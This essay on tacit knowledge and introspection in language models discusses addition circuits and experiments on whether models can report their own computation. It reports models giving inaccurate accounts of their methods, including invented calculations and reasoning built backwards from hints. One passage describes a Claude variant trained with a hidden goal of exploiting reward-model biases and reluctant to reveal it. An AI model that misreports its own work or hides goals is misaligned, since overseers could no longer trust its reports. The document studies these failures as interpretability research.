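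Davies doubted that neural networks with distributed representations, which spread each piece of information over many units, could have tacit knowledge. Such a network may represent "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the two representations share no property, nothing guarantees that the same mechanism processes both, so the network fails the condition of syntactic structure.

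Budding replies that this condition is too strict for language models. She proposes requiring only that similar meanings have nearby representations. A model's embedding provides these, and they can lead the model to process similar inputs in the same way. But inputs with nearby representations could still go through separate mechanisms, so the weaker condition establishes little without direct evidence of causal systematicity.

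For that evidence, Budding cites a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J. They located the MLP layers that seemed to supply a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, and edited the weights so that the model associated the tower with another city. The change largely carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged, as expected if the edit had reached a shared mechanism.

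Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over or affected other facts. Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023 and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the method had located the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the model normally uses the edited part to retrieve the fact.

### Applying the conditions to addition

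The inputs and outputs of all the adding systems in the table stand for numbers, dates or times, so they all satisfy semantic description. The other conditions separate them:

| System | Does one mechanism serve all the sums? | Tacit knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with an entry for every pair | No, each entry serves one pair | None of addition |
| Bag of heuristics | No, each rule of thumb serves some of the sums | Of many small rules |
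| Fourier network | Yes, for all 12,769 pairs | Of modular addition |
| Llama's 28 shared neurons | Largely, for small numbers in four tasks | Of addition, in part |

A complete lookup table gives the correct answer to every sum, but changing one entry affects only one answer. Some of the mechanisms that researchers call lookup tables have broader effects. Claude's feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is used in many different sums, so it is a shared mechanism for a narrow rule about last digits.

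The bag of heuristics also passes the test for tacit knowledge of narrow rules. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off one type of neuron, accuracy fell more on the problems covered by that type's rule than on others, which is roughly what Budding would expect of a shared mechanism. But if the model contains only such rules, none of them is the rule for addition. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes a standard view of neural networks that fits this case, on which a theory stated in rules describes an idealised part of the network's behaviour, but the network's tacit knowledge of those rules doesn't explain that behaviour. The conclusion about addition would change if the neurons turned out to be parts of the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe, because together they would carry out one method for every sum.

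The Fourier network passes the test most clearly. It uses the same five frequencies for every pair of numbers, and it can no longer add when researchers remove the corresponding part of its neurons' activations. It may even satisfy Davies's strict version of syntactic structure, because the embedding gives the number 36 the same cosines and sines whatever the other number is.

This network also shows that tacit knowledge of a rule can come before conformity to it. The network had at least part of the structure that Davies requires before its answers fit the rule, while the memorised answers still interfered with new pairs.

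Which rule a network tacitly knows depends on the level of description. Clock and pizza networks both have shared mechanisms for adding modulo 59. Only the clock network multiplies the cosines and sines of the two numbers, so only it tacitly knows the rule researchers state for it.

The evidence is less clear for Llama. "August" and "8" are different tokens, so any property they share must arise between the embedding and layer 18. The successful transfers between sums and questions about months suggest that the model puts the two tasks into a common form by that layer. But the model has other ways of adding besides the 28 neurons, and the evidence doesn't cover the step from 14 to February. Llama's correct answers about months therefore don't show that it tacitly knows a general rule for wrapping round.

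### Understanding spread over many mechanisms

A person who can explain a procedure can probably carry it out. Matthieu Queloz and Pierre Beckmann argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that this inference is unsafe for language models. It assumes that the same understanding supports both abilities, but in a model they can depend on separate mechanisms.

One analogy compares a language model to a jury whose members are replaced each morning. The new jurors work only from the notes that earlier panels left on the table. Some notes are expert and others careless, and nobody is in charge, but on the last day the jury has to deliver a single verdict. In a transformer, each panel corresponds to a layer and the table to the residual stream.

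A model's explanation can differ from what it does. Claude, for example, described adding by carrying, which works but isn't the method it used. Queloz and Beckmann also discuss a case that Mancoridis and colleagues reported in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. But when it completed a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said that they don't.

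A model can explain a rhyme scheme, fail to write a rhyme that follows it, and then spot the error. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "Potemkin understanding", meaning a façade. Queloz and Beckmann think this label goes too far, because the model could explain the scheme and spot the error. The failed rhyme alone doesn't show whether the model lacked a suitable mechanism, didn't activate it or applied it wrongly, or whether other mechanisms overrode it.

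Queloz and Beckmann therefore hold that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry", internal structure that matches the parts of the subject relevant to the task closely enough to give reliable answers. The circuitry must be present, active, correctly applied to the case and in control of the output. They distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its hold, which depends on how reliably the circuitry governs the model's behaviour.

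A model trained on taxi routes in Manhattan shows why researchers separate these requirements. Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that it nearly always produced legal turns but did much worse when they forced it to take detours, and they concluded that it had not learned the street map. Beckmann and other researchers later recovered an accurate map from its activations and traced the errors to a mechanism that lost track of the taxi's position on it. Many of Llama's mistakes about months likewise came from a step after the model had added correctly.

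Good performance can also be misleading. In a study that Queloz and Beckmann cite, GPT-2 learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative partly by relying on the names of actors who appeared mostly in one kind of review. Swapping in another actor's name often reversed the classification.

This account conflicts with Davies's if a model has several reliable methods for the same task. Suppose it uses one mechanism for sums below 100 and an unrelated one for larger sums. Under Davies's conditions, it tacitly knows two narrower rules but not one rule for addition. Queloz and Beckmann would say it can still understand addition, since they require only that some sound circuitry produce each answer. Their definition is more useful for deciding whether to trust a model, but Davies's conditions are better for deciding whether it knows the rule that researchers state, because a model could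 meet Queloz and Beckmann's definition without following any single rule.

### Whether the rule gives researchers the skill

Someone who learns the Fourier rule could use it with a printed table. The table would list the cosine and sine of each number from 0 to 112 at each of the five frequencies, 1,130 entries in all. To add 80 and 50 modulo 113, she looks both up at frequency 14 and finds a cosine of 0.85 and a sine of −0.53 for 80, and 0.34 and 0.94 for 50. The angle-addition identities give

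cosine of the sum: (0.85)(0.34) − (−0.53)(0.94) ≈ 0.79

sine of the sum: (−0.53)(0.34) + (0.85)(0.94) ≈ 0.62

These are the table's entries for 17 at that frequency, and 17 is the right answer, since 130 − 113 = 17. One frequency is too weak alone, so she repeats the calculation at the other four, scores all 113 candidates and picks the highest. Doing everything the network does takes 1,150 multiplications. Two decimal places are enough, because over five frequencies the right answer scores much higher than the others.

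She will get every sum right if she multiplies carefully, but she hasn't acquired the network's skill. She relies on a table and on multiplication, which she could already do, and subtracting 113 would be much quicker. Without the table, she can still state the rule but can hardly use it. Ryle would have expected this, since he argued that people can apply a rule well or badly. If every competent act required consulting a rule first, he reasoned, consulting that rule would require consulting another, and so on without end.

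Stanley and Williamson can accept that the woman with the formula lacks the skill and still maintain that know-how is knowledge of a fact, because on their view she may know the relevant fact without grasping it practically. They compare this to a man who looks in a mirror, sees that someone's trousers are on fire and doesn't realise they are his own. He has a true belief about himself, but not in the form that would make him put out the fire. Similarly, a novice can watch a cyclist and learn that the cyclist's way of riding is a way for her to ride, without being able to do it.

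Logic makes part of this analysis exact. If K stands for "she knows that" and w for a way of adding, the two claims to distinguish are

K ∃w (w is a way for her to add)

∃w K (w is a way for her to add)

The upper line means only that she knows there is some way. The lower line means that there is a particular way that she knows to be one, as Stanley and Williamson require. Wang (2016), in *Beyond knowing that*, draws the same contrast between knowing that someone committed a murder and knowing who did. Even the stronger form may not be enough. Wang cites the logician Jaakko Hintikka's point that "the first speaker" may be a useless answer to the question of who gave the first speech. How a person identifies the thing she knows about can therefore matter in other kinds of knowledge too, so Stanley and Williamson's appeal to practical grasp seems less like an exception made just for knowing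 how.

But the appeal explains nothing if grasping a way practically just means being able to carry it out. Their view that all know-how is knowledge of facts also has the awkward consequence that the Fourier network either doesn't know how to add or knows a fact without having anything Stich would count as a belief.

#### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can also learn from a model without receiving a stated rule. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach top chess players ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions associated with multi-move plans. They kept the directions that another AI system could learn to use and that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.

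The researchers then chose chess positions that illustrated each idea and gave them to four grandmasters, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four ideas, studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then tried new puzzles on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

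| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but the numbers are small, and the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before. The puzzles before and after were also different, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their difficulty may have varied. Part of the improvement may have come from the players learning to expect unusual moves.

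The idea of improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's seems to have carried over. The grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles before the lesson and in two of four afterwards. Another idea, playing for space while behind in material, did not carry over. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected its move in a later puzzle because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material.

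The lessons consisted of positions and moves, so they can't show whether a written rule would have worked better or worse. They do suggest that people can learn some of a model's skill from examples, at least if they are already experts. But in the final test, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else. Schut and colleagues suspect this was because the grandmasters were more used to other strategies.

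## What it means that a model cannot report its method

After tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. They then asked it to explain briefly how it got that. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1) to get 9.

The trace had instead shown a rough total near 92, a last digit of 5, and no carrying. But the researchers had traced a bare sum, and Claude might have used another method in conversation. To check, they computed a second attribution graph from the 95 in the conversation and found the same features. Claude's explanation and its method both rely on a stored fact about adding 6 and 9. But the researchers found nothing that matched the carried 1 or the separate sum of the tens in the explanation.

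Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to Claude having learned the two abilities in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying. It learned to add by getting better at predicting sums, which did not require its method to match anyone's description. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic says only that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference.

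The second graph shows where the 95 came from, but the researchers did not trace where the words about carrying came from, so their caution is reasonable. If their account is right, a model whose training text explained sums by rounding (36 + 60, minus 1) should describe rounding, whatever its circuits do, and someone could test this.

### How a report can fail

A model can fail to report its method for several reasons, and it takes different tests to tell them apart.

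The small transformer that adds modulo 113 has no language in which to report its method. It can output only scores for numbers, and checking its list of possible outputs is enough to establish this. The lack of a report is therefore no evidence about what the network knows, because a network with perfect knowledge of the rule would output the same 113 scores.

**The model has no concept for its method.** A language model might add by rotating positions on circles even if it learned nothing about angles from its training text. Researchers could test whether the model lacks the concept by describing the method as someone else's and asking the model to apply it to new sums. If it can, something else prevents the report. Claude would probably pass, since its method requires only the ideas of a rough total and a last digit.

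**A model can hold information that its explanation leaves out.** Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave small language models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence claiming that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence often changed the model's answer, and Eftekharizadeh could recover the option attributed to the expert from the activations, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned the expert. One test is to find the information with a probe, change it, and see whether the explanation changes. Apparent omissions can also have mundane causes. Explanations in this study stopped after 48 tokens, and an automatic search for mentions of the expert missed eight. In seven of those, the limit had cut off the text just before the relevant noun.

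The phrase "the information" can also be ambiguous when it refers to a method. Claude's feature for sums near 92 carries information about the sum. Even if Claude could use that feature while explaining itself, it would also need an internal record that it had reached 95 using an estimate, and it may not have one.

The natural reading of Claude's reply about carrying is that the model describes the usual human method instead of its own. Researchers could test this by picking problems that the model solves in different ways and checking whether its descriptions change with the method. Anthropic's other examples suggest that the result may vary. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, its features matched the steps it wrote. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint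 about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there.

**The model could report and does not.** Anthropic also describes a variant of Claude trained to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting biases in reward models, the models that score outputs during training. The variant was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked directly, but the researchers found features for it. The features don't prove that the variant could have put the goal into words. Stronger evidence would be the model stating the goal when asked in a different way, such as after being given a different role, without any new information about the goal. That would show it already had the ability. If no way of asking works, researchers still can't tell whether the model was unable to answer or only reluctant to.

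### Whether Claude answered a different question

Claude may not have failed, because "How did you get that?" can be a request to show that the answer is right. Claude's reply does this, since anyone can follow its steps and arrive at 95.

Choi (2026) argues in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* that when people ask "why did you say that?", they usually want reasons that would make the answer make sense, rather than a trace of the activations behind it. People could not supply such a trace either, since nobody can report what their neurons did. On this view, a language model explains itself well if its reasons are correct for the subject.

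The argument works for many everyday questions, but people can also want a true account of the method used, which is neither a justification nor a description of neurons. A pupil who copies 95 from a neighbour and then recites the carrying procedure has given a sound justification but a false report, and the difference matters even to a teacher who knows nothing about the pupil's neurons. Claude's reply was in the first person and the past tense, so it would ordinarily be read as a claim about what Claude had done. It would also mislead anyone trying to predict Claude's mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry gives answers that are ten too low, and only on sums that involve a carry. A poor estimate combined with a correct last digit could make the answer ten too high or too low on any sum.

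Asking two separate questions would help to show which one Claude was answering:

- Show that 36 + 59 is 95.
- What steps led you to output 95? They may not be the ones taught in schools. If you can't tell, answer that you can't.

If Claude described carrying only in response to the first, its original reply was probably a justification. If it described carrying in response to both, it was making a false report. Researchers could also follow up by asking Claude whether it had really carried a 1 or was showing how the sum can be done. But models tend to go along with what a question suggests, so a retraction would be weak evidence by itself. Researchers would need to ask the same question about a sum for which Claude had written out the carrying, where it should stand by its account. The published exchange contains only the original question, with a request to be brief that may have favoured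 a textbook answer.

### What people can and cannot tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". He meant that people perform skilled activities, such as balancing on a bicycle, without being able to describe what they are doing. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, quote him and also argue the converse, that people sometimes make assertions about mental events to which they may have no access. Claude's account of carrying is closer to what Nisbett and Wilson describe.

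In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which the researchers had chosen to bring particular words to mind later. Ocean–moon, for example, was meant to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the pair raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had given each answer, the students almost never mentioned a word pair, though nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs. They explained that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

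When the researchers asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. These answers were unreliable too. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students who reported one was up to 2.4 times the number the researchers estimated had been influenced.

Nisbett and Wilson also described the experiment to people who had not taken part and asked them how likely each pair was to affect each answer. Their guesses tended to agree with the students' own reports, and both were slightly negatively correlated with the real effects. The researchers concluded that people explain their responses with general theories about what causes what, and that their correct reports come from theories that happen to be right. Lindsey and colleagues give much the same account of Claude, except that it draws on explanations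 in its training text instead of shared theories.

The evidence about people is weaker than its reputation. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they say their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also concede that participants who named another cause may often have been right. For example, if the word pairs raised the rate of expected answers from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave one would have done so anyway.

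In their best-known study, they asked 52 people to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned its position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of this result confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper may be able to describe how she went about choosing without knowing that position influenced her.

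That distinction limits the comparison with Claude, because the shoppers overlooked a cause, while Claude misdescribed the steps. Nisbett and Wilson give a closer human parallel, taken from the psychologist George Miller. People asked for their mother's maiden name answer at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they can usually say only that it just came to them. Claude also produced 95 without writing down any steps, but when asked how, it described a procedure. A person who adds 36 and 59 deliberately is better able to report her method, because she is aware of intermediate results and can usually tell whether she carried or rounded.

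Nisbett and Wilson could estimate how many students the word pairs had influenced, but not which ones. With a model, researchers can ask the same question with and without the influence and examine the activations in both runs.

### Why a transcript cannot settle the matter

Eftekharizadeh's experiments, published in September 2026, take advantage of this. The models answered 2,116 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of test problems for language models, once with and once without the sentence about the expert. With the sentence, the three main models, which have 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, chose the named wrong option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. In their explanations, the models attributed the answer to the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

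Two accounts fit these transcripts equally well. The model may construct its explanation from the question and answer alone, or the expert's opinion may influence which reasons it gives, even though the explanation never mentions that opinion. An explanation that did mention the expert would not show that the model was reporting its method, because it could be repeating the opinion from the prompt. Similarly, a model that did carry the 1 in a sum could describe carrying only because people usually explain addition that way.

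Researchers therefore have to examine the computation that produces the explanation, and Eftekharizadeh shows how easily the results can mislead. In one test, he copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, which shifted the model's prediction of the next word by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of what they represented. Without that comparison, the first result would look like evidence that the explanation uses the same information as the answer.

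Another test used the activation pattern that records which option the expert named. In the three models, this pattern accounted for 94% to 97% of the variance in how the activations changed when the expert named a different option. Removing it from Llama-3.2-3B shifted the start of the explanation 0.28% as much as rewriting the expert's sentence did. This effect was tiny but clearly above zero, and larger than the effect of removing a comparable random pattern. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the fitting procedure with the labels for the expert's choice scrambled. The resulting pattern carried no information about that choice, but removing it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The test would have looked successful if the random pattern had been the only comparison.

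He proposes a general standard based on such cases. For every result that seems to show that an explanation uses some cause, researchers should run the same procedure with the identity of that cause removed, and count as evidence only the amount by which the original effect exceeds the effect in this control. They should also measure how much each intervention changed the activations. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard in one test, but the intervention in that test changed the activations roughly three to twelve times as much as the control interventions did, which could explain its larger effect.

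The expert may still influence the explanations even though they fail the standard. Eftekharizadeh describes the link as "not established", because the influence might run through parts of the model that he did not test. His design also changes two things at once, because an expert who names a different option also stops agreeing with the answer the model has to explain.

Nobody has reported a test of this kind on Claude's explanation of 36 + 59. Researchers could alter the features for the rough total at the point where Claude answered, leave the 95 in the conversation unchanged, and measure whether the explanation shifts. They would need to compare any shift with the effect of an equally large change to features unrelated to the size of the sum. Claude's explanation never mentions an estimate, so any influence might show up only as small changes in the probabilities of its words.

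## What experiments show about models' access to their own computation

To count as introspection, a model's report about its own computation must be accurate and must be caused by the process it describes. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call these conditions faithfulness and grounding in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*.

Claude's account of carrying the 1 was inaccurate, but even an accurate account would not have been enough to show that Claude had access to its own computation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer. The model probably learned that answer in training and would give it whatever its architecture was. The paper also requires the state being reported to influence the report internally, rather than through text the model has already written. For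 example, a model steered towards the ocean may write a few sentences about waves, read them, and conclude that something is pushing it towards the ocean. Anyone else could draw that conclusion from the text, so the report would not show privileged access.

### Why the experiments need controls

Researchers test grounding by changing an internal state and asking the model about it. The model can give the right answer for reasons that have nothing to do with introspection, so they compare its reports with three kinds of control:

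- **Sham trials.** The researchers ask the same question but change nothing. Without these trials, a model that always claims to notice a change would get a perfect score.
- **A text-only observer.** Another model, or an unaltered copy of the same one, sees only the visible text. If it answers just as well, the report doesn't show access to anything private.
- **Matched random disturbances.** The researchers disrupt the computation in a meaningless way. If the model reports these as often as the change under study, it may be noticing damage in general. The random change should also disturb the output equally, because a random change of the same size usually does less damage.

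A common score for comparing altered trials with sham trials is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model's reports rank a random altered trial above a random sham trial, with ties counting as half. If a model answers only yes or no, this simplifies to

AUROC = 0.5 + (H − F)/2

where H is the share of altered trials in which the model reports a change and F is the share of sham trials in which it does. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that reports a change in 95% of altered trials and 90% of sham trials scores only 0.525. One that reports a change in 20% of altered trials and never in sham trials scores 0.6.

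### Inserting concepts into Claude

Lindsey represented a word such as "bread" by recording Claude's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network, added the resulting pattern to the residual stream at one layer, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word.

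Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did better than the other Claude models Lindsey tested.

Most trials failed. Weak injections usually went unreported, and strong ones often took over the response. After one injection, Opus 4.1 answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The success rate also depended on whether the prompt told the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept.

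Injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model also detected random patterns less often than concepts, in 9 of 100 trials, even though Lindsey had to make these patterns much stronger to get any response. In another version of the prompt, he invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still reported injections in 18% of trials, so it wasn't claiming to detect them only so that it could mention the concept.

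Another experiment tested whether models use their earlier states without being asked to introspect. Lindsey asked the model for a word that came to mind, forced its answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. If he had injected "bread" before the forced answer, the model more often accepted the word as its own. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" only afterwards, did not have this effect. The model's reply about whether it meant the word therefore depends on its activations before the word appeared, which satisfies grounding. However, the model also made up reasons for choosing the word, even though Lindsey had inserted it.

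### The circuit behind the detection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B, an open model, detects injections. In the layers just after the injection, features that they call evidence carriers respond to the disturbance, and different concepts activate different carriers. Gate features in later layers push the model towards answering "No" by default, but the evidence carriers suppress them, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

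A single direction that makes the model say yes explains only part of its ability to detect injected concept patterns. Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts, A and B, and injected both A − B and B − A. The model detected both in 23.3% of pairs, which could not happen if detection depended only on that direction, because the two patterns are exact opposites. When the researchers swapped only the part of a pattern along that direction with the same part from a poorly detected concept, detection fell from 66% to 39%.

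The ability to detect injections depends on how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text. Before this training, Gemma reported injections in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. Macar and colleagues also examined OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published copies from several stages of training. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to prefer the better one. Training on example responses alone did not produce it.

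Later training may also hide part of the ability by teaching models to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations, which raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. AUROC rose from about 0.55 to 0.78. Some models that answer "no" may therefore be failing to report something that other parts of the network have detected.

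### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent responses and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported one when nothing was injected (30 trials for Qwen, 50 for Llama). But they named the right concept much less often, in at most 13.9% of responses for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

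Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of these guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it, such as "toast" for "bread". When simply asked to name a word, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%.

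Lederman and Mahowald also raised correct naming more than detection by putting the injected word into the conversation beforehand, as if the model had said it. In Qwen, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its response, it named the right concept far less often. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, then name the right concept mainly because the injection pushes them to talk about it. Macar and colleagues likewise found that detection and naming rely on largely separate mechanisms.

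Even the detection results need caution, because injection can make a model say yes to questions that resemble the one about injected thoughts. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At a setting where this did not happen, it still claimed to feel like it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the real question, so this bias does not explain the whole effect. But a false-alarm rate of zero in sham trials does not rule out the bias, which appears only after an injection. Lindsey's unrelated questions could have missed it too.

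### When reports are no better than chance

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used stricter controls and found no ability in models to report changes to their own computation. Ferrara ran eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters on ordinary test questions, altered part of the computation, and asked the models whether anything had changed. The alterations included scaling or replacing activations, so they usually did not correspond to a concept the model could name. He took more than 78,000 measurements across sham trials, random disturbances and a text-only observer.

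The most precise result comes from Ferrara's 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The AUROC was about 0.5007, which means the models reported a change only 0.14 percentage points more often when there was one. Ferrara used an equivalence test to estimate an upper limit on the true effect, and put the advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. Even the small advantage he measured depends on dropping unusable answers, because the result fell below chance when he counted them as evidence of no change.

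Qwen and Mistral both performed at chance, but in opposite ways. In the smaller comparison of all eight models, Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, while Mistral reported a change in 94.9% of altered trials and 89.5% of sham trials. Mistral would have looked almost perfect if only successful detections had been counted.

Ferrara then trained probes on the activations to distinguish altered trials from sham trials. The probes were right 95.8% of the time for Qwen and 75% for Mistral, compared with 50% for guessing. In later layers, they made no errors on the 48 test cases. The information was therefore present in the network, and Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs in turning the internal state into words.

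Each probe learned from 144 labelled examples of altered and unaltered activations, while the models had to work out from the question alone what a change would look like, so the comparison between probes and reports favors the probes. A version of Qwen trained to report these changes identified all 200 test trials correctly, which shows that a model can connect such changes to its reports, but training had to create or strengthen that connection.

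Some of the information did reach Qwen's output. Ferrara asked for a confidence rating with each answer. Qwen always said that nothing had changed, but its average confidence was 0.62 in altered trials and 0.86 in sham trials. Ranking trials by confidence gave an AUROC of 0.647. This was the largest of eight results, so chance may have inflated it, but Ferrara got almost the same figure when he rescored the unusable answers. Lederman and Mahowald saw something similar inside their larger models. When these models denied an injection, the middle layers had made "yes" much more likely relative to "no", often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, before later layers suppressed it. A confidence rating may pick up a signal too weak to change the answer.

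Ferrara's results are weak evidence about larger models. Opus 4.1, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B may be better at reporting changes because of their size or their training, and Ferrara's alterations also differ from concept injections. Two of his eight models rarely gave a usable answer. The random disturbance matched the alteration's effect on the output only in Qwen2.5-7B. It was about 40% too disruptive in Mistral, and in the other models he matched only the alteration's size.

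The observer control was also weak. It was an untrained copy of the same model, and in the main experiment it saw only the original question, because the altered model had not yet written an answer. This hardly affects the negative result, since the reports did no better than the sham trials. But attributing a positive result to introspection would have required a much stronger observer.

### Content that can reach a report

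Injection experiments treat a model's activations as if any part of them could reach a report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that only a small part can. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and looked for directions in its activations that make it more likely to produce a given word, either immediately or later. Let h be the list of activations at one layer and token position, and h_final the list after the last layer at the same or a later position. They calculated

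J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

over many positions and 1,000 prompts. J is a table showing how small changes in h typically change the final list. Multiplying h by J, and then by the weights that turn the final list into logits, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens. Averaging over many prompts separates what the model is ready to talk about from what it happens to be about to say.

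Only a few of these word directions are strongly active at any moment. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of up to about 25 of them the J-space, which accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. They compare it to the global workspace, which in one neuroscience theory makes a small selection of information available to many brain processes at once.

To test whether a model's reports depend on the J-space, researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the pattern for each concept into a part inside the J-space, which held 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then tried to replace the model's chosen concept with another, using one part at a time at equal strength. The new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-space part and in 5% with the remainder. The remainder's effect disappeared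 when the researchers prevented it from influencing the J-space in later layers.

A result from Gurnee and colleagues qualifies Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion that models cannot tell what has changed. They injected directions for single words into Sonnet 4.5 while it read the user's message. They then stopped the injection and wrote the start of the model's response, a claim to have detected a thought. In most trials, the model went on to name the injected concept, so it seems able to retrieve a concept from its earlier activations. But because the researchers supplied the claim of detection, the result doesn't show that the model would have noticed the injection on its own.

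Information outside the J-space can still guide behaviour. In one experiment, the model continued a passage whose lines all broke at about the same width, which requires counting characters. It broke its lines correctly, although no numbers appeared in the Jacobian lens. Changing the J-space to replace numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties did not affect where the lines broke. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. After the same replacement, it answered 65. Similar results across eleven passages suggest that the model uses a character count in both tasks but moves the count into the J-space only when it needs to report it or reason with it.

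In other cases, the information is in the J-space but the task doesn't depend on it. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic reports that Claude still conversed normally when researchers blocked its J-space, but lost what the company calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

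Intermediate results in arithmetic can also appear in the J-space. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. These results don't show how the model got 21 from 4 and 17. Numbers also gave the weakest results in a related test, where replacing one number word with another in the J-space often failed to change answers that depended on the number. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or store them in a form that the lens misses because it looks only for single tokens.

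### Describing a procedure

To report an injected concept, a model must detect that something is unusual and perhaps name it. Describing how it adds 36 and 59 requires much more, because even if the model could report the rough total and the last digit it computed, it might have no record of how it combined them.

The circuit that Macar and colleagues found probably wouldn't help a model describe how it does ordinary addition, because the circuit detects departures from what the model normally does. Detecting injections is therefore poor evidence that a model can describe its normal methods, though a model that fails to detect them may still be able to. The models Ferrara tested did even worse when he asked for details of a change. In 967 of 1,184 altered trials, they answered that they couldn't name the layer where it had happened.

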